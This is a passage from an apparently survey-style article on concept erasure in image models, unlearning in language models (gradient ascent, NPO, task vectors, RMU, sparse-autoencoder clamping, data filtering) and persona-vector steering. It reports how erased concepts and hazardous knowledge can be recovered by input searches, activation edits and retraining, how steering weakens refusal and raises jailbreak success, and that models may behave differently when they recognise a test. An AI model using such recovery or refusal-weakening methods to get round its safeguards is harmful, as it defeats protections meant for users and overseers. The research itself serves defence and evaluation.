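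The results depend on which weights the training changes. Changing only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, mostly affects prompts that name the concept. This suits removing an artist's style, because it leaves other styles largely intact. Changing the other layers has a broader effect, which suits removing nudity that can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The broader version reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134 across 4,703 test prompts. In a separate test on ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%. It also recognised the other nine less often, in 63.2% of images, down from 78.2%. Churches were especially hard to erase. The edited model sometimes removed the crosses but kept the building, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the images.

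Raising the strength η from 1 to 10 removed more of the nudity (92%, up from 83%) but also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

### Choosing what to draw instead

Other methods tell the model what to draw in place of the erased concept. One approach, by Kumari and others, trains the model to treat the concept as a broader category, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new cross-attention weights directly, so that the concept's name leads to the chosen replacement. In general, these methods minimise

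‖ε_new(cₑ) − ε(cₜ)‖² + ‖ε_new(cₙ) − ε(cₙ)‖²

The first term makes the erased concept cₑ behave like the replacement cₜ, and the second keeps the model's output for a neutral concept cₙ unchanged.

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how the replacement affects other concepts. They chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds and vehicles, and generated 500 images of each concept after every erasure. Erasing "English springer" made images of other dogs worse but had little effect on most vehicles and buildings. Images of oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) got worse whichever concept was erased. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, so it may have learned them poorly to begin with.

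They then tried seven replacements for one concept in each group. A synonym caused the least damage but failed to erase the concept. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best replacement in all five groups was a closely related concept that wasn't a synonym, such as another spaniel for the English springer. Kruszewski and colleagues found that people interpret "not a dog" in a similar way, by thinking of close alternatives.

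Bui and colleagues built a method that searches for such replacements automatically. They erased five of ten object classes at a time and checked whether each object was among a classifier's top five guesses.

| Model | Erased objects not recognised (%) | Other objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 88.9 | 56.1 |
| UCE | 100.0 | 49.5 |
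| MACE, another weight-editing method | 97.6 | 72.8 |
| Automatic choice of replacement | 95.7 | 95.6 |

The new method also trains the model to preserve its output for the replacement, so the choice of replacement may not explain the whole improvement. *SELECT* (2025) found that some concepts are much more sensitive to this choice than others, and that the side effects again mainly affect close neighbours.

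Erasing a concept doesn't strictly require replacing it with another. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) edit the text encoder using safe prompts that mark the boundary of what is allowed, without mapping the concept to any of them. When they made the safe prompts by just deleting the forbidden word, erasure still worked, though hostile prompts succeeded 4.0% of the time on one benchmark, up from 1.2%. They attribute the increase to prompts such as "a woman taking a bath", which still suggest nudity after the deletion.

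### Descriptions get past many erasures

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts. They asked for each concept by name and with descriptions that avoided the name, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail for "dog". The table gives average results for 79 kinds of object. The first two columns show how often the erased object still appeared, and the last two show how often the model could still draw other objects.

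| Model | Erased object, by name (%) | Erased object, long description (%) | Random other objects (%) | Similar objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 10.3 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 26.2 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

MACE almost eliminated objects when prompts named them, but the objects still appeared in nearly a third of images made from long descriptions. This is a partial success, since the original model drew the object from 76.8% of the descriptions. Without that comparison, a reader might mistake the original model's failures for successful erasure. For celebrities, the original model produced the right face from a description less than 8% of the time, so high scores on those prompts are weak evidence that the erasure methods work.

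Erasure methods can miss versions of the erased concept while damaging its neighbours. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately CLIP recognised a model's generated images after "cat" was erased from the model. With Erased Stable Diffusion, accuracy fell from 100% to 14% for cats but remained at 47% for British Shorthairs, a cat breed. A stronger method, Receler, reduced accuracy for British Shorthairs to 14%, but also reduced it from 100% to 27% for tigers and from 94% to 12% for lynxes. Accuracy for hot-air balloons and houses was unaffected. Cats and lynxes share most of their visible features, so it is hard to erase one without damaging the other.

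### Gone, or only avoided?

Gandikota and colleagues originally said their method removed concepts permanently and that even users with access to the weights couldn't get around it, but later tests contradict this. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish avoidance, where the model is steered away from a concept it can still generate, from removal, where it becomes unlikely to generate the concept under any conditions.

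They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles, using searches for unusual inputs, partly finished pictures and changes to the sampling process. When they searched for unusual inputs, the erased concept returned in about two thirds or more of images for UCE and the narrower version of Erased Stable Diffusion, but in fewer than one in ten for three more aggressive methods. However, those three drew unrelated concepts recognisably only 50% to 60% of the time, compared with at least 70% for the others.

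No single test was enough. Some methods held up against the input search, but models edited with them still completed partly finished pictures of the erased concept. That result is harder to interpret because an unfinished picture already contains information about the concept, so a model might complete it without having retained much of the concept.

As erasure became stronger, the methods closer to removal often came to replace each concept with one consistent substitute, while Erased Stable Diffusion produced varied pictures like those from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether different concepts shared a substitute.

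*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) showed that brief further training can bring erased concepts back, which suggests that erasure had left in place much of what the model uses to draw them.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent audit. It tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts by changing the edited models' activations using information from the original model. Of the 67 combinations of method and concept that could be tested, 40 met the paper's standard for recovery, which included a clear advantage over random changes. Recovery met that standard in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for art styles and copyrighted material.

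Those figures probably overstate recovery. They use the better result from two versions of the audit for each case, and the researchers made design choices after seeing some of the test results. An automatic detector also counted some pictures with cat fur but no cat as successes. In a new test with a fixed procedure, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 for random changes. That rate fell short of the original standard. Human raters, judging a separate sample, saw a cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images and in 1 of 20 controls.

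The audit also can't show whether the edited model had kept the concept. The audit's changes to that model carried information from the original model, so they may have put the concept back rather than uncovered it. A failure to recover the concept is also inconclusive, because a different change might have worked.

### The case for erasure as a filter

An erasure method doesn't need to remove every trace of a concept to be useful. Most people who use an image service type ordinary prompts and can't inspect or change its activations. Anyone able to run the audit by Shi and colleagues already has the original model and could use that instead. For ordinary users, it matters how often the concept appears in response to realistic prompts, and the better methods perform well on that measure.

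The case for blocking a name is strongest when the name is nearly the only way to ask for something. The original model rarely drew the right celebrity from a description, so blocking the name prevents most images of that person. In tests by Wei and colleagues, UCE reduced the share of images showing a named celebrity from 89.7% to 0.3%. Artists' styles are similar, because few users could describe a living illustrator's brushwork well enough to reproduce it. Objects and nudity are harder to block, since people can describe them in many ways.

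Erasure also takes little compute. Retraining Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered pictures to try to solve the nudity problem took 150,000 hours of GPU time. The model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts in a test where Erased Stable Diffusion produced 134 after 1,000 small training steps. Newer methods are even faster, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one GPU with little damage to others. A company could therefore respond to a complaint on the day it arrives.

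Users can't switch off an edit to the weights as they can a separate safety checker. They easily disabled the checker that came with the first Stable Diffusion, because they had the code. Someone who downloads a model with a concept erased can still retrain it, so erasure from public weights mainly makes the concept harder to recover. On a hosted service, users can't retrain the model, and the company can also check finished images for concepts that users describe without naming.

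## What happens when training is run in reverse to make a model forget?

Language models can memorise private details, copyrighted books and dangerous technical knowledge. Unlearning in these models usually starts from a collection of unwanted texts, called the forget set, whereas erasure in image models usually starts from a concept's name. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on those texts. Retraining from scratch without them would achieve this, but it costs too much to repeat for every deletion request. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to undo the effect of training, and the most obvious is to run training backwards.

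### Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point

In ordinary training, a program computes the loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the text y after the prompt x. It then adjusts the weights to lower this loss. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise it, which amounts to minimising

L_GA = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set

Ordinary training slows down by itself because the loss approaches zero as the probability of the training text approaches 1. Gradient ascent has no such limit. As the probability of the unwanted text falls from a tenth to a thousandth to a millionth, its logarithm falls from −2.3 to −6.9 to −13.8, with no lower bound.

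The push also gets stronger as the model forgets, when it is least needed. If the unwanted text is a single word with probability π, the gradient of log π with respect to the word's logit is 1 − π. This is small while the model is nearly certain of the word and largest once the model has stopped producing it. Constant negative guidance has the same flaw, since it pushes an image away from "cat" hardest when the image already shows a dog.

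Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of running training in reverse, or gradient ascent, catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer profiles of 200 invented authors, in which a model learns all the profiles and then has to forget some of them. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else, and researchers can compare it with a model trained without the profiles to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent came closest to that comparison model at the sixth training step. After that, the match got much worse, and continued training led to gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

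### A push that fades

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, replaces the loss with

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log( 1 + (π/π_ref)^β )

where π_ref is the probability the original model gave to the same text, and β is a positive number that controls how quickly the push fades. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA multiplied by a weight:

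W = 2π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β)

At the start, π equals π_ref and W is 1, so the two methods are the same. As the unwanted text becomes less likely, W shrinks towards zero. The table shows the size of the push on the logit of one unwanted word that had a probability of 0.5 in the original model.

| Current probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
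| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.020 | 0.77 |
| 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

With β = 0.1, the push fades slowly for a single word but much faster for a long answer. If each of 50 words becomes a tenth as likely, the ratio π/π_ref for the whole answer is 10⁻⁵⁰, and W is about 0.00002.

NPO still moves the model further from its starting point with every step. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic model, this distance grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

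On TOFU, a statistical test compared each unlearned model's outputs with those of a model that had never seen the profiles. When the task was to forget 10% of the data, only NPO combined with continued training on the remaining data passed, meaning the test found no significant difference. With adjusted settings, this combination passed even at 90%. This is encouraging, but the test covers only outputs, so it doesn't show what remains in the weights. The model answered questions about forgotten authors fluently but with the wrong details. This is roughly the intended behaviour, since a model that was never trained on an author's profile also tends to make up details.

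Researchers now use NPO as a baseline for newer methods. On a benchmark for forgetting news articles, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports average scores of 0.56 and 0.59 for two versions of gradient ascent, 0.63 and 0.64 for two versions of NPO, and 0.66 to 0.70 for three later methods.

### The reversed reward of 2019

Gradient ascent alone makes a model produce gibberish because nothing keeps its output close to ordinary language. An accident at OpenAI reversed the training signal for a model that was still kept close to ordinary language.

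Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. People chose the best of several continuations, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices with a score r. Reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to maximise

R = r − β log( π/ρ )

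where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it. On average, the second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words even when the reward had the correct sign.

During one training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the KL penalty's sign. Training therefore optimized for negative sentiment "while still regularizing towards natural language".

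The outcome described requires −r − β log(π/ρ), with the reward reversed and the penalty intact. Reversing both terms of the formula, as the description could be misread to say, would have rewarded the model for moving away from natural language. The bug most likely reversed R as a whole and then reversed the penalty again, which restored its original sign.

A small example shows why the penalty's sign matters. Suppose only three continuations are possible and β is 1. The last three columns give each continuation's probability after perfect training.

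| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | Correct signs | Only r reversed | Both terms reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.9 | 2 | 99.9% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Offensive | 0.1 | −3 | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| Gibberish | 10⁻²⁰ | −1 | about 0% | about 0% | 100% |

When training penalises departures from the original model, the best strategy is to give each text a probability proportional to ρe^(r/β), where ρ is the text's probability under the original model, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Reversing only the reward changes this to ρe^(−r/β). Gibberish stays rare in both cases because its ρ is tiny. If the penalty is reversed too, the best strategy is to produce only the text with the highest value of −r − β log ρ, and the −β log ρ term favours whatever the original model was least likely to write.

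The kind of text the model produced depended on how people had defined the bottom of the scale. Following their instructions, raters gave the lowest scores to continuations that were sexually explicit or otherwise offensive. The model learned to produce only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening was, and not the sad story that a speaker might call the opposite of a happy one. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

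### Subtracting what fine-tuning added

Another way to reverse training is to let it run forwards, record how the weights change, and subtract that change. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, where θ_pre stands for a model's original weights and θ_ft for its weights after fine-tuning on some task. To make the model worse at the task, they compute

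θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

With λ = 1, this equals 2θ_pre − θ_ft, which reflects the fine-tuned model through the original one. The reference point is therefore a working model, whereas reflecting an embedding through zero uses a point that may have no meaning. The step also has a fixed size, set by λ, which the researchers chose using separate validation data, while gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point.

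*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* tested this on CLIP, with eight image-classification tasks to forget and ImageNet as a control for general classification. The paper also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting change from its original weights. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

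| Model | CLIP, tasks to forget (%) | CLIP, ImageNet (%) | GPT-2, toxic outputs (%) | GPT-2, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 94.0 | 72.6 | 57 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |

In CLIP, adding a random vector of the same size reduced ImageNet accuracy as much as adding the negated task vector but barely affected the target tasks, so the forgetting depended on the vector's direction. In GPT-2, gradient ascent eliminated toxic text only by destroying the model's ability to write. Subtracting the toxic vector worked better than fine-tuning on inoffensive comments, which left 1.8% of outputs toxic.

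*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for a simplified classification setting, that subtracting a task vector can remove one task while preserving tasks that are unrelated to it or contradict it. The proof does not cover the difficult case of tasks that depend on the same knowledge.

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) applied negated task updates from one image model to a different one, scaling them by a factor λ. At λ = 0.5, accuracy on the unwanted task fell by 23.0 percentage points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.7. At λ = 1, the losses were 35.2 and 6.7 points. The second half of the step therefore lowered accuracy on the unwanted task about half as much as the first half did, and lowered ImageNet accuracy about three times as much. Beyond λ = 1, in the target models that responded to the method, accuracy on the unwanted and control tasks fell at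 similar rates, so stronger negation just made those models worse.

### Pushing activations in a random direction

*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The first version of RMU compared a model's activations for prompts such as "You are a novice at [hazardous topic]" and "You are an expert at [hazardous topic]", then trained the model to shift its activations on hazardous texts in the novice direction.

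Further tests showed that this direction wasn't important. As *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) explains, the method worked because it made the activations larger, and random vectors of the same length worked equally well. RMU therefore picks a random direction u and trains the model to minimise

‖h_new(x) − cu‖² + α‖h_new(z) − h_old(z)‖²

Here x is a hazardous text, z is an ordinary one, and h_old and h_new are the activations at one layer before and after unlearning. The constant c sets the target size of the new activation, and α sets how strongly training protects ordinary text. RMU therefore replaces the activation for a hazardous topic with a vector that represents neither the topic's absence nor its opposite.

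RMU worked much better than earlier methods. In Yi-34B, it lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 30.7% on the biology questions and from 49.7% to 29.0% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. In the smaller Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered biology accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% and MMLU accuracy by one point. LLMU, which relies partly on gradient ascent, lowered biology accuracy only to 59.5% but lowered MMLU accuracy by more than 13 points.

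Unlearning did more damage to subjects closely related to the target than to distant ones. RMU greatly reduced Zephyr's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, though it preserved college-level biology and computer science. In another test, making a model forget international and professional law reduced its accuracy on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%. Erasing cats from image models also made them worse at generating lynxes and tigers.

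In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue that steering representations toward a random direction makes RMU models less confident about every next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies. RMU worked less well in middle and later layers, so they propose an adaptive version.

A harmless question can trigger the same behaviour if it contains a single word from the forgotten topic, according to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025). The paper compares the word to a backdoor trigger and adds random noise during training as a remedy. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the indiscriminate push and proposes changing only selected features.

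### Zero is not negative enough

Sparse autoencoder features are a more targeted way to change activations. They are never negative, so setting one to zero should mean its concept is absent. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) compared setting features to zero with setting them to negative values.

The experiment used two small Gemma models and the biology questions from WMDP. To exclude lucky guesses, it included only questions that a model answered correctly for all 24 orders of the four options. For one model, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

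One feature responded to text about evolution and natural selection, and it was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero wherever it was active, the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 0.99. Values down to −5 also changed little. Between −10 and −15, C became the more likely answer, and by about −20 its probability was above 0.99. The feature's highest natural value in these texts was 10.88, so −20 is nearly twice as far from zero as the feature reached without editing.

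Setting the feature to zero probably had no effect because other features carried enough of the same information. Setting it to a negative value did more than remove the knowledge, because the model became confident in a wrong answer, whereas losing the knowledge alone should have made it uncertain. When Farrell and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the options, the model got 19 wrong, close to the 18 expected from guessing. For other questions and features, it got between 2 and 24 wrong, so the edit doesn't reliably reduce the model to guessing.

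Changing this one feature had small side effects. Performance on unrelated questions didn't drop until the feature's value went below −30. But removing knowledge across many questions required changing 10 to 20 features, and this harmed unrelated multiple-choice answers more than RMU did for the same amount of forgetting. The feature method seemed to affect the prediction of ordinary text less than RMU did.

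The researchers also tested whether the direction of the negative push mattered. They still used the original features to detect biology, but pushed activations along the directions of random features. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. The direction therefore matters in Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2B any large disturbance may be enough if it is applied when the features detect biology.

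*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a conditional version of the method preserved more harmless knowledge than the original version or RMU. The original version doesn't change the weights, so the model still contains everything it knew. That may be acceptable for a hosted service, where users can't switch the edit off.

### Does forgotten knowledge come back?

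Changing the weights doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge either. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that further training on cybersecurity texts restored the performance that RMU had removed. *EvoMU* (2026) retrained models on part of the biology material they had unlearned, and the effect of NPO quickly disappeared. The effect of EvoMU's own method lasted for about 800 training steps, but by 1,000 steps all the models had recovered to similar levels.

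In these tests, a model can learn material from the retraining texts even if it never knew it before, so relearning is evidence of hidden knowledge only if it happens faster than it would in a model that never knew the material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes this comparison. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the forgotten TOFU answers rapidly. Models unlearned with the paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as models trained without those answers.

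The evidence is stronger when a model recovers forgotten answers from texts that don't contain them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on separate, harmless data, and identifies similar sentence structure as a cause. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that other researchers have found the same failure in diffusion models, where training on unrelated concepts brought back an erased one.

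One possible explanation is that unlearning makes a model less likely to express knowledge but leaves most of the underlying structure in place. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers such a theory, in which training on a related topic can strengthen the part of the model that still contains the knowledge. The theory covers gradient ascent and NPO, but only for knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, so it doesn't apply directly to facts learned in pretraining.

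*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines the weights more directly, in networks whose knowledge takes the form of logical clauses. Researchers erased a clause, then trained the network on unrelated ones to see whether recovery reversed the erasure or came from a different change. The relevant weights moved back almost entirely along the direction of the erasure, so the unrelated training largely undid it. Large language models may behave differently, but this would explain how harmless training can restore knowledge that isn't in the training data.

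As with erased image models, the danger depends on who can retrain the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* proposes RMU mainly for hosted models, whose developers can repeat the unlearning after any further training, just before release.

### Signs that a model has unlearned something

Unlearning can also reveal what a developer tried to hide. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) report that unlearning leaves lasting traces in a model's answers and internal representations, and that classifiers can detect them. Farrell and colleagues noticed a crude example in an RMU model, which chose option A for 62% of questions, up from 25% before unlearning. There is no obvious reason why a model that had never learned the material would choose one letter so often.

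*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) points out that somebody may be able to infer which information a model has unlearned, even when that information can no longer be retrieved. This is a particular problem for privacy, because if a person asks a company to remove their details, signs of the removal could reveal that the model once contained information about them.

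### Leaving the material out from the start

Developers can avoid having to reverse training by never training on the unwanted material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without texts related to biological threats.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Another version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless, which lowered the share removed there to about 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

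The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models' greater resistance would be expected if they had to learn the material, not just recover it.

The comparison is limited because the models were small and not very capable, and O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information at once.

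Filtering also requires developers to know before training what to exclude. If someone later asks to have their data deleted, or researchers discover a new hazard, developers still have to choose between unlearning and an expensive new training run.

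## Can subtractive steering serve as a safeguard?

Developers can reduce an unwanted trait without retraining the model by subtracting a steering vector while it runs, so that it flatters users less or invents fewer facts. They can also add a trait's vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from picking up that trait. Evaluators use subtraction to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, hoping it will behave as it would with real users.

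### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, in an Anthropic research programme. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, hallucination (stating invented facts) or being "evil". To find one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and ask it questions that tend to bring the trait out. A second model discards the replies that don't show it. The researchers repeat the process with the opposite instruction to get contrast replies. As with other steering vectors, the persona vector at each layer is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method.

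Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested two uses of the hallucination vector in a case where hallucination is hard to separate from learning new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events that happened after its training data ended. They expected this to make the model hallucinate more, because a new true fact resembles an invented one to a model whose earlier training supports neither.

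Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting the vector after training or adding it during training could bring hallucination back to its original level, a score of about 20 out of 100. Subtraction reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Addition left accuracy at 79% and did not lower the MMLU score. Subtraction probably did so much damage because stating a recently learned fact depends partly on the same tendency to say unfamiliar things that leads to hallucination.

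### Why adding a trait during training prevents it

Researchers can stop a model from becoming evil by adding the "evil" vector during training, rather than subtracting it. This works because they remove the vector afterward, leaving what the weights learned while it was there.

A one-dimensional example shows the steps. Let h be the model's own level of the trait, which starts at 0, and suppose that the training data fit best when the total level is 3. During training, the researchers add a fixed amount a, so the loss is

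½(h + a − 3)²

Gradient descent changes h until h + a = 3. The researchers then stop adding a, which leaves the model with h = 3 − a.

| Amount added during training | Loss before training | Trait level after training, with the vector removed |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 |

When the vector supplies exactly the level of the trait that fits the data, training doesn't need to change the weights. If the vector supplies more, training pushes the model's own level below zero to compensate. Subtracting the vector during training would make the trait worse.

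Grant and colleagues measured this push in Qwen2.5-7B as the cosine between the "evil" vector and the direction in which training would move the activations. On "evil" training data, the cosine was 0.0122, meaning that training would strengthen the trait. With the vector added at strength 2, it was −0.0214. Both values are small because most of the push is in other directions. Training without the vector moved the model's activations 5.7 units forward along the "evil" direction. Training with it moved them 7.0 units backward, so the model had in effect learned to subtract the vector.

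In the real model, the protection kept improving as the vector got stronger, even after the loss began to rise. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, close to where the push changed sign, and above a strength of 1 it was higher than with no vector. But the "evil" score after training fell from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. A common explanation for the protection is that the vector accounts for the trait in the data, which lowers the loss and leaves less to learn. This fits the first part of the table, where the loss falls as a rises to 3, but not the last row or the real model at strengths above 1. A higher loss isn't what protects the model either, since a random vector of the same length raised the loss about as much and gave almost no protection.

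To test whether the push matters, Grant and colleagues trained the model without any added vector but forced the push along the "evil" direction to be negative. After one pass through the data, the "evil" score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 in normal training. Doing the same along a random direction gave 91.5. But removing the push along the "evil" direction gave 89.6, so the model can also acquire the trait by other routes, which the one-dimensional example does not include.

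### How well prevention holds up

The direction of the vector matters for prevention. On the strongest "evil" data, the matching vector lowered the score from 91.7 to 33.3, while a random vector left it at 98% of the undefended score and a sycophancy vector at 95%. The method also helped models that already had the trait. When Grant and colleagues continued training an "evil" model on "evil" data, its score ended 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

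The vector can also keep a model from learning harmless habits. In one experiment, every "evil" training reply was also in capital letters. At strength 2, the vector cut the share of the trained model's text in capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the "evil" behaviour, but they also blocked the capitals.

Prevention works poorly for hallucination when the training data consist of hallucinated answers. The vector lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 in Qwen3-4B. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) also found only partial suppression in three models. Chen and Arditi had more success, possibly because they added the vector at every layer instead of one, or because their training data were true facts.

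A prompt can serve a similar purpose. In inoculation prompting, developers use the training prompts to tell the model to show the trait, then remove that instruction after training. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompting protected about as well as the vector at matched settings (31.6 against 33.3), but did much less to reduce a trait the model already had.

### Side effects on refusal

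Tang and colleagues also tested whether prevention changes how models respond to harmful requests. They fine-tuned models on hallucinated or sycophantic replies, with and without the matching vector. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded after fine-tuning, and the trait score with the vector at its highest strength, 3. Without the vector, trait scores were between 89 and 100.

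| Model | Training data | Harmful requests, no vector (%) | Harmful requests, with vector (%) | Remaining trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

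The hallucination vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. Fine-tuning on hallucinated replies seems to have weakened refusal by itself, and the vector may mainly have prevented that damage. The sycophancy vector had small effects, and their direction varied by benchmark. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench result didn't change, the score on a second benchmark fell from 67% to 61%, which is an improvement, and compliance with unsafe requests on a third rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. Coherence and MMLU scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects.

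Ordinary steering, applied while the model runs, has similar side effects. Li and colleagues found that adding vectors for sycophancy, openness and self-awareness generally weakened refusal, while adding vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights strengthened it. The success rate of plain harmful requests usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak prompts, the change ranged from a 57-point rise to a 50-point fall.

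These effects roughly reverse when a vector is subtracted instead of added, so subtracting the sycophancy vector tended to strengthen refusal. But subtracting the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which a developer might do to make a model less prejudiced, tended to weaken refusal.

Li and colleagues traced this to a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Vectors strengthened refusal when they pointed partly along this direction and weakened it when they pointed partly against it. In 17 of 18 combinations of model and request type, the cosine with the refusal direction explained 61% to 98% of the differences in the vectors' effects, although each model had only nine vectors. The exception was the smallest model under one jailbreak, which showed no relationship.

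Li and colleagues then projected the refusal direction out of each steering vector. This reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For Qwen 14B under one jailbreak, the change shrank from 20.6 to 17.4 points. If overlap with the refusal direction were the whole cause, the change should have nearly disappeared. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers restore the component they removed. The vectors that overlap with the refusal direction may also share something else that affects refusal, which a correlation across nine vectors can't rule out.

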